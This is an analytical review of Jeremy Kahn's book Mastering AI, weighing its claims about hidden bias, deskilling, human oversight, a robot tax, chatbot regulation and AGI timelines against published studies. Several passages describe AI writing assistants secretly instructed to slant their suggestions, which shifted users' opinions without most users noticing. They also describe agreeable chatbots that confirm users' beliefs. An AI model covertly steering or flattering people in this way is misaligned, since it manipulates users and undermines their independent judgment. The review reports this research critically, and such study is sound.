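Kahn's argument about hidden bias is the easiest part of the book to check because it rests on a published experiment. *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think*, an excerpt published in Fortune, begins with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who told Congress in 2019 that technology companies compete for attention by stimulating emotions such as fear and anxiety. Kahn argues that personal AI assistants will make this worse by giving each user "the ultimate filter bubble", a flow of information that mostly confirms what the person already believes.

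Part of the problem is that companies train chatbots to be agreeable. Kahn writes that the best-known ones contradict famous conspiracy theories, but on disputed subjects such as Israel and Palestine they tend to reply that the topic is complex and people feel strongly on both sides. He also has little hope for chatbots with open political leanings, such as the "anti-woke" one that Musk promised, because he expects them to inflame the culture wars. There is some tension in this argument, because a chatbot that says there are two sides is not confirming the user's opinion, and Kahn goes on to suggest that regulators could require chatbots to present alternative viewpoints. He presumably wants the same balance with more evidence and more willingness to correct mistakes.

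He is more troubled by influence that users don't notice, and the experiment tested for this kind of influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to a control group that wrote alone, 508 to a writing assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to one that was critical of it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Whenever a writer paused, it suggested how the text might continue, and the writer could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it.

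People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, according to a separate group of 500 judges who labelled the sentences without being told to look for any effect of the assistant. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains some of this, since people who finished quickly shifted most, but those who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted too. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

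The assistant also changed what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of the answers, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Researchers usually call effects of about 0.2 small, but an average effect of that size can still move ten people in a hundred to a different answer, which would matter a great deal in a vote.

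Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their view, and 30% did when it opposed their view. New arguments probably don't explain the whole effect, because participants' writing differed from the first sentence instead of drifting gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written that social media is good comes to believe it.

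Kahn reports the main finding correctly but is imprecise about the design. He describes people writing an essay "for or against a particular position", but they gave their own opinion. He also leaves out that the researchers deliberately made the bias strong to see what was possible. They picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They also surveyed participants soon after they finished writing, so the experiment cannot show how long the change lasted. These details matter because Kahn goes on from the experiment to the racial and gender biases that models absorb from their training data, and imagines an assistant for doctors that wrongly treats Black patients as less sensitive to pain. This could well happen, but a doctor has training and can check a medical claim, while the participants were members of the public giving an opinion.

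Later work supports Kahn on the central point. Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, the Cornell researcher Kahn quotes, led a follow-up with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. It appeared in Science Advances in March 2026 and covered topics on which people hold firmer views, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reported that the effect was stronger than that of showing people written arguments, and that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent it.

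The result about warnings makes one of Kahn's proposals look weaker. In the excerpt he says the only way to combat hidden bias is to make companies reveal more about how they train their models and allow independent audits. If people's views shift even when they know about the bias, telling them about it won't protect them. Audits could still help, but only if someone can force the company to fix the model. His proposal to ban companies from paying for favourable answers holds up better, because it would remove one source of bias before it reached the user.

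### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Kahn's warning about thinking skills combines three claims that need different evidence. People might defer to AI when it is wrong, never learn a skill because AI always does the work, or lose a skill they once had.

There is good evidence that people defer to AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 32.72% of the time when the system disagreed with them, but only 0.3% of the time when it agreed, so the chance to reconsider doesn't by itself explain the changes. Changing one's mind after hearing another opinion is often sensible, but this system was biased, and working with it made people's own judgements more biased.

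Something similar happened with skilled workers. Shervin Khodabandeh, who co-hosts the podcast on which Kahn spoke to MIT Sloan Management Review, described a controlled study of about a thousand consultants at his firm, BCG, conducted with researchers from Harvard, MIT and Wharton. Consultants with ChatGPT did better on creative tasks such as devising a campaign. On business problem-solving, which consultants are supposed to be good at, the tool did less well and reinforced wrong answers because people relied on it too much. Khodabandeh took this as proof that AI takes critical thinking away, but the results he described concern how well people work with the tool. Consultants who accepted its wrong answers might still reason as well as before without it.

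As evidence that software can keep people from learning, Kahn cites the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen, whose research found that people who solved problems with helpful software never developed good strategies of their own. This failure to learn is closer to what worries Kahn, and it applies most clearly to students and new employees, who have not yet learned the skill.

The claim that people lose skills they already have is the weakest of the three on this evidence. Kahn's main example is that younger people who grew up with GPS navigate much worse than older adults. But older adults have also had decades more practice navigating, and the two groups differ in many other ways. A better study would test people unaided, give half of them an AI assistant for several months, and then retest everyone without it. Kahn's concern is reasonable, particularly for writing, where practice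 clearly matters, but he is more confident that people lose existing skills than his examples justify.

### An assistant for every knowledge worker

In its NetGalley description of *Mastering AI*, the publisher makes a bolder forecast, that AI copilots will be "a must for every knowledge worker" within five years. The deadline is the summer of 2029, so the forecast has not failed yet. It is also vague, since "a must" could mean that employers require copilots or only that people without one fall behind.

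Kahn expected AI tools to be "copilots rather than autopilots", because AI needed supervision and could not do all the tasks that make up most jobs. He also argued that cheaper professional services would find many new customers, so greater productivity need not mean fewer jobs.

His reporting from November 2026 complicates this. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of firms with more than one person stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and let a founder run a company without hiring. These founders have adopted AI, so the figures support Kahn's view of how useful the tools would be. But an agent that does the work of an employee the founder would otherwise have hired is closer to an autopilot. Nobody loses a job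 in such a firm, and mass unemployment need not follow, but AI is replacing labour here in a way that his picture of assistants working beside existing workers does not capture.

### Extinction, ranked last

In his launch newsletter, Kahn ranked extinction low among AI's dangers, calling the chance that a superintelligent system could threaten humanity "remote" but "not completely nonexistent". As in 2023, he thought the risk deserved some effort, as long as this did not distract from or crowd out work on AI's more immediate problems.

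Work on one danger can crowd out work on another only if both need the same scarce resource. A few researchers studying how to control superintelligence take little away from people investigating voice-cloning fraud. Lawmakers' time is scarcer, so crowding out is more likely to show up in laws. Kahn told Alation that the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates how companies use AI but also covers models so general that the model itself needs rules, so the EU could evidently address both in one law. In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by autumn 2024, so a law about extinction cannot have displaced one about present harms.

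California is a harder case, because its legislature did spend time on a bill about catastrophes. Many provisions of SB 1047 would have applied only after an incident that caused more than $500 million in damage. Kahn thought it was "not a bad piece of legislation", and the objections he described were about personal liability, open-source developers and companies that adapt someone else's model, not about distraction from present harms. Britain fits his worry best, because it has an AI Safety Institute but no new AI law. But the British government might have passed no law even without the institute.

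The two kinds of work can also help each other. Kahn wants regulators who can see what AI companies are building, and the same inspectors could check for both dangerous capabilities and biased lending models. So his warning is reasonable as advice about budgets, but these cases give little reason to think that one kind of work was actually crowding out the other.

His low ranking also fits poorly with what he asked for. According to Fortune, he said at the launch that nobody should build a superintelligent system until people had worked out how to control it, and that governments should limit what companies can build. That is a much bigger demand than some money and a few smart people, since it might stop the leading companies from doing what they most want to do. Kahn could make it sound modest in 2024 because he thought superintelligence was "a ways off", so the limits would not affect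 anyone for years.

### The singularity, two years on

Kahn's view of when AGI would arrive was fairly consistent in 2024. At the book's launch he thought it might come in the next decade. A few months later he told Alation that he did not expect it within five years, although some people at the leading labs did. His main reason was that AI systems need vastly more examples than a person does to learn a subject, and he saw no solution coming soon. He compared AGI to self-driving cars, which always seemed ten years away while driver assistance slowly improved.

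By 21 November 2026 Kahn was writing a cover story called "Welcome to the singularity". It opens with the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Musk and Altman have said much the same, and Hassabis says humanity is "in the foothills". Kahn treats the label as open to interpretation, but says the "extraordinary acceleration of change" is not up for debate.

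Kahn has also changed his definition of the singularity since the book. In 2024 he defined it as the arrival of a single AI system that equals or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task. In the cover story it is the point when AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. That could happen without such a system, so Kahn is not conceding that AGI has arrived when he welcomes readers to the singularity.

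Kahn's evidence for the acceleration is uneven. Stripe told Fortune that sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that its typical new customer in 2026 was earning 50% more than new customers had at the same stage a year earlier. But these figures cover only Stripe's customers, and some of the growth could come from Stripe winning business from competitors. The evidence from mathematics is much stronger. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Kahn reports that some mathematicians are grieving and that people may need years to understand all the proofs.

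Those proofs are hard to reconcile with a central claim of the book, that AI imitates thought and creativity but in most cases cannot do "the thing itself", and probably never will. A correct proof is a proof no matter what produced it, even if an imitation of sympathy may not be sympathy. The proofs also show why Kahn's comparison with self-driving cars misled him. He saw inefficient learning as an obstacle to AGI, but a model can transform a field very rapidly without learning as efficiently as a person.

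Kahn's view of the pace has therefore clearly changed. In the cover story, he describes "an unnerving sense of vertigo" and a feeling that AI is moving too fast to control or understand. He had already called the moment "vertigo-inducing" in the book and warned that speed left less time to act, so this worry is not new, and it doesn't show how likely he now thinks extinction is. But he can no longer rely on superintelligence being far away. Two days before his cover story appeared, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. If they are right, the limits Kahn called for in 2024 would have to be in place within about a year.

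## What does the book propose, and would it work?

### People in charge of grave decisions

Kahn's top remedy is to keep human judgment and empathy central to decisions that can ruin someone's life. In his launch newsletter, he listed law enforcement, military affairs, lending and welfare as areas where such decisions arise. He fears that officials will defer to software that is wrong, and that software will apply a rule correctly in a case where a person would have made an exception. He told the trend-forecasting service LS:N Global, for *How to Master AI*, that people must keep the ability to make "irrational but merciful decisions". He thinks AI can't do this because it has no lived experience and can only imitate empathy.

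Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee any of this, and Kahn supplies much of the evidence. He told LS:N Global of reports that Israeli military analysts, who were short of time and could not see why an AI system had chosen a target, would "rubber-stamp" its choice. His book describes a Georgia Tech experiment in which people kept following a robot that had repeatedly made mistakes. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that NASA tried many ways of getting people to supervise automated systems attentively, and that only introducing faults at random intervals worked.

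Human supervision can also make decisions less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%, so the human check added four wrong decisions per hundred. Across the experiments, explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference, although designers often add these features to help people supervise.

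Kahn could reply that accuracy isn't the only aim, and that a welfare claimant is owed a hearing from someone who can show mercy. That is a good reply for welfare, but an official with two minutes per case doesn't have time to show mercy. His suggestion that people draft first and then ask the AI to criticise the result is a better answer. A loan officer who worked this way would form a view before the software could influence it. But the bank would save little labour, so it would have much less reason to buy the software.

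The EU AI Act comes closest to making this remedy law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. The high-risk list covers many uses in policing, credit scoring and welfare, but the Act exempts military systems. For those, Kahn expects an "arms control mentality" instead of a ban, because the United States, Russia and Britain would oppose one. He has in mind, for example, a restriction on drones that recognise faces.

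The oversight duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a 2026 regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight obligations are unchanged. Whether the obligations work will depend on details the standards bodies are still writing, such as how much time a reviewer must have and whether anyone tests reviewers with deliberate errors, as NASA did.

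### Complements, not replacements

Kahn's second remedy is to build AI that extends what workers can do. Most benchmarks compare AI with people, and developers tend to build what scores well, so he also wants human-AI team benchmarks, which score people working with an AI system. He gave Alation two examples. Developers of a copilot for accountants should have to show that accountants using it are more productive and still detect fraud, "not just can it pass the CPA exam". Developers of medical AI should have to show that it improves patients' health, whereas the US regulator often approves it after tests on historical data. Kahn would let professional bodies set many of these standards, since they have no interest in seeing their profession's work get worse.

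The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues shows that the result of such a benchmark depends heavily on what it compares. The paper appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2024, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). Its experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. A positive effect size means that the human-AI combination did better.

| Comparison | Effect size |
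|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Kahn describes his benchmark as a test of how well people perform with AI. Such a test would make most AI tools look like good complements to workers, even where the person only makes the results worse. To find out whether the worker adds anything, the benchmark also has to score the AI alone.

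The last two rows are a problem for Kahn's remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. But AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so people now have the advantage on fewer tasks. A fair benchmark might therefore show companies that they should automate, which is the opposite of what Kahn wants.

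One way around this may be to divide the task between the person and the AI in advance. Only three of the experiments did this, with positive results, but three is too few to be conclusive. People and AI can also help each other if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because their errors partly cancelled out. This suggests combining separate judgments instead of asking a doctor to approve the AI's.

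Kahn found support for his view in an experiment at Procter & Gamble. *AI improves both individual and team performance, new study finds* (Kahn, 2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned staff to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4-based assistant. Each pair had one commercial and one technical specialist. The published version of the study, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, covers 791 people. Average quality was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI than for individuals without AI. It was 0.37 higher for individuals with AI and 0.39 higher for pairs with AI, so one person with AI did about as well as two people.

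Kahn warned readers not to conclude that companies should shrink their teams, because pairs with AI produced "far more" of the ideas that judges placed in the top 10%. In the published figures, about 15% of submissions from pairs with AI reached the top 10%, compared with 9.5% from pairs without it and 8% from individuals with it. The gap between pairs with and without AI could easily be chance, and the gap between pairs and individuals with AI narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Even if the latter gap is real, two people working separately with AI, each with an 8% chance, would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one top idea. The result is therefore a reason for a company that needs breakthroughs to keep two people, but not much of a reason to pair them. A company content with good average ideas could still let one of them go.

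The experiment also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed. Many participants submitted text with more than three-quarters of the sentences written by the AI. When choosing which of their five ideas to develop, pairs without AI picked their best one about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. That suggests human judgment still has value here, and that using AI may weaken it.

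Kahn did not expect the evidence to restrain managers. He wrote that many would "grab at the labor and time savings" and that it would take "braver executives" to keep people and aim higher. If he is right, better measurement won't be enough, and companies will need a financial reason to keep their staff.

### A tax on replacing workers

Kahn's robot tax is meant to supply that reason. He told Alation that a company would pay only if it was deploying AI and carrying out mass layoffs while its profits were growing. A failing business that cut jobs to survive would pay nothing. Tax officials would not have to prove that AI caused the layoffs. Kahn chose this cruder test because the versions economists had described to him would be hard for any tax agency to administer.

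Kahn gave no rate for the tax, so suppose it is $20,000 per lost job. An insurer employs 100 claims handlers at $80,000 each and buys an AI system for $2 million a year. The insurer can dismiss 60 of the handlers, or keep everyone and take on more business.

| First year, in $ millions | Dismiss 60 | Keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 4.8 | 0 |
| Profit from extra business | 0 | 4.0 |
| Cost of the AI system | −2.0 | −2.0 |
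| Gain before the tax | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Robot tax | −1.2 | 0 |
| Gain after the tax | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The tax reverses the decision in this example only because there are enough new customers. If the extra business brought in only $3 million, the insurer would still dismiss people. The insurer would also pay the tax once but save on wages every year. Dismissing workers is worth $0.8 million a year more than keeping them, so the insurer would recover the tax in 18 months. To change the decisions of companies that plan ahead, the tax would have to be much larger or continue for years.

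Companies could also avoid the tax. Alation's chief executive, Satyen Sangani, compared it to an American rule on labelling sesame, which led some food manufacturers to add sesame to their products so that they would not have to clean their production lines. A company facing Kahn's tax might leave vacancies unfilled, spread its layoffs over several years, or buy the service from a supplier that never had the staff. The growing number of one-person firms that use AI agents would never pay it because they have nobody to dismiss, so the tax might help them take business from the employers it is supposed to encourage.

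Economists have found some case for taxing automation, though mostly for different taxes than Kahn's. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%, which encourages companies to automate even when machines are barely better than workers. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a robot tax makes sense only until workers who can't easily change occupation retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best rate at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The argument against a robot tax is that it discourages useful investment, and that a government could instead let companies automate and tax their profits to help those who lose out. These studies support a modest tax on machines, or lower taxes on labour, over a penalty for layoffs, which could also make employers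 wary of hiring.

According to *Why We Need a Robot Tax* (Kovnat, 2024), a summary of the book, Kahn wants to tax mass layoffs but denies that mass unemployment is coming. These positions seem contradictory, though Kahn can answer that the tax is about wages and who gets the gains, not the total number of jobs. Its success would then depend on whether it raises wages, and he offers no evidence that it would.

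### Chatbots that argue back

To stop chatbots from confirming whatever their users believe, Kahn suggests legally requiring them to challenge misinformed beliefs, and perhaps also to present other viewpoints and the evidence for them. In the book excerpt, he points to Project Debater, an IBM system that could find evidence for both sides of an argument. He would also encourage subscriptions, because a company paid by its users has less reason to serve advertisers.

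There is good evidence that a chatbot can change a false belief. In a study published in Science in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and judged almost all of them true. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, while a customer who dislikes being corrected can switch to another chatbot. The researchers had also decided beforehand what the chatbot would argue, and Kahn himself told Alation that such persuasiveness could serve very bad purposes in the wrong hands.

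The harder problem is who decides what is false. Kahn told LS:N Global that chatbots should use sources "considered reliable and trustworthy and not fringe ones", but someone has to decide which sources qualify. Requiring several viewpoints doesn't avoid this, because a chatbot that gave both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would be spreading the falsehood Kahn wants it to correct. A regulator would first have to decide which questions are open to debate.

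Kahn told Alation that Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to check their answers against a written "constitution", polled Americans on what the document should contain. About two-thirds agreed on a set of principles, but the other third vehemently disagreed and wanted the truth told even if it offended people. Kahn wondered whether each user could supply a constitution, which would respect the disagreement but let people build their own filter bubbles. People would agree most easily on a law covering well-known conspiracy theories, but the main chatbots already contradict those. A law covering disputed political subjects would do more, but a government could use it to promote its own views.

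Kahn's proposal to ban payments for favourable answers avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what is true to enforce it. He was less strict in the Alation interview than in the book, saying that if advertisers may influence answers at all, the chatbot should disclose it. However, warnings failed to protect people in the hidden-bias experiments.

### Could any of this become law?

Reviewers liked the book but disagreed about how useful its proposals were. Publishers Weekly called it a "helpful roadmap" and highlighted Kahn's demand that crime-prediction software have equality as a goal alongside accuracy, to make up for past racism in the data. The Kirkus reviewer praised the book's fairness but said its "key weakness" was how anyone would devise and implement its "Goldilocks" solutions. The reviewer wrote that political institutions had not dealt well with technology so far, and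 that the social consensus Kahn hinted at seemed "more hopeful than realistic".

That autumn, Kahn told Alation that Congress should pass a law setting out general principles and leave the details to a federal agency, which could take expert advice and revise its rules without a new vote. He opposed leaving regulation to the 50 states. He also said that many people at the leading AI companies wanted such rules because competition kept pushing them to go faster than they liked, even though OpenAI lobbied against regulation. His proposal is a sensible design for a regulator, but it doesn't explain how to get the votes in Congress. Kahn was "pretty convinced" that the US government would act within a few years, but he predicted very little regulation if Donald Trump won the election.

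Trump won, and in January 2025 he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which Kahn had described as nearly the only federal regulation of AI. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). The think tank CSIS noted in *France’s AI Action Summit* that the organisers had moved from the earlier summits' focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. Fortune ran Kahn's newsletter on the summit under a headline that called it "a fork in the road" and left open whether the chosen path led to prosperity or disaster. His book had proposed a narrow path between the two seven months earlier, but the newsletter reported that governments had turned towards speed.

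In September 2025, California went ahead without Congress and adopted SB 53, a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Kahn wanted to avoid this kind of state-by-state regulation, and the law deals with catastrophes rather than the everyday harms he considers more urgent.

Europe is a better test of the Kirkus objection, because it had already passed the AI Act, whose main principles Kahn called "very sensible". He had told Alation that companies might treat the Act as a worldwide standard, but also that it might be too onerous for small businesses. The Digital Omnibus addressed the second concern by simplifying some duties for smaller organisations, and it also postponed the high-risk rules, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real"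 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that Brussels had only gained time. Supporters of strict rules instead object that the delay lets officials use high-risk systems for another year without the oversight duty.

Europe retreated only in part. Companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system since August 2026, and new bans aimed at non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse took effect on 2 December. These rules concern harms that almost everyone condemns, and companies can comply without reorganising how they work. The Kirkus reviewer's doubts have proved justified for Kahn's main remedies, which would cost companies money or require governments to settle political disputes. The exceptions are measures that need no legislation, such as a hospital testing whether an AI tool improves its patients' health before buying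 it, or an accountancy body requiring its members to do their own analysis before they consult the software.
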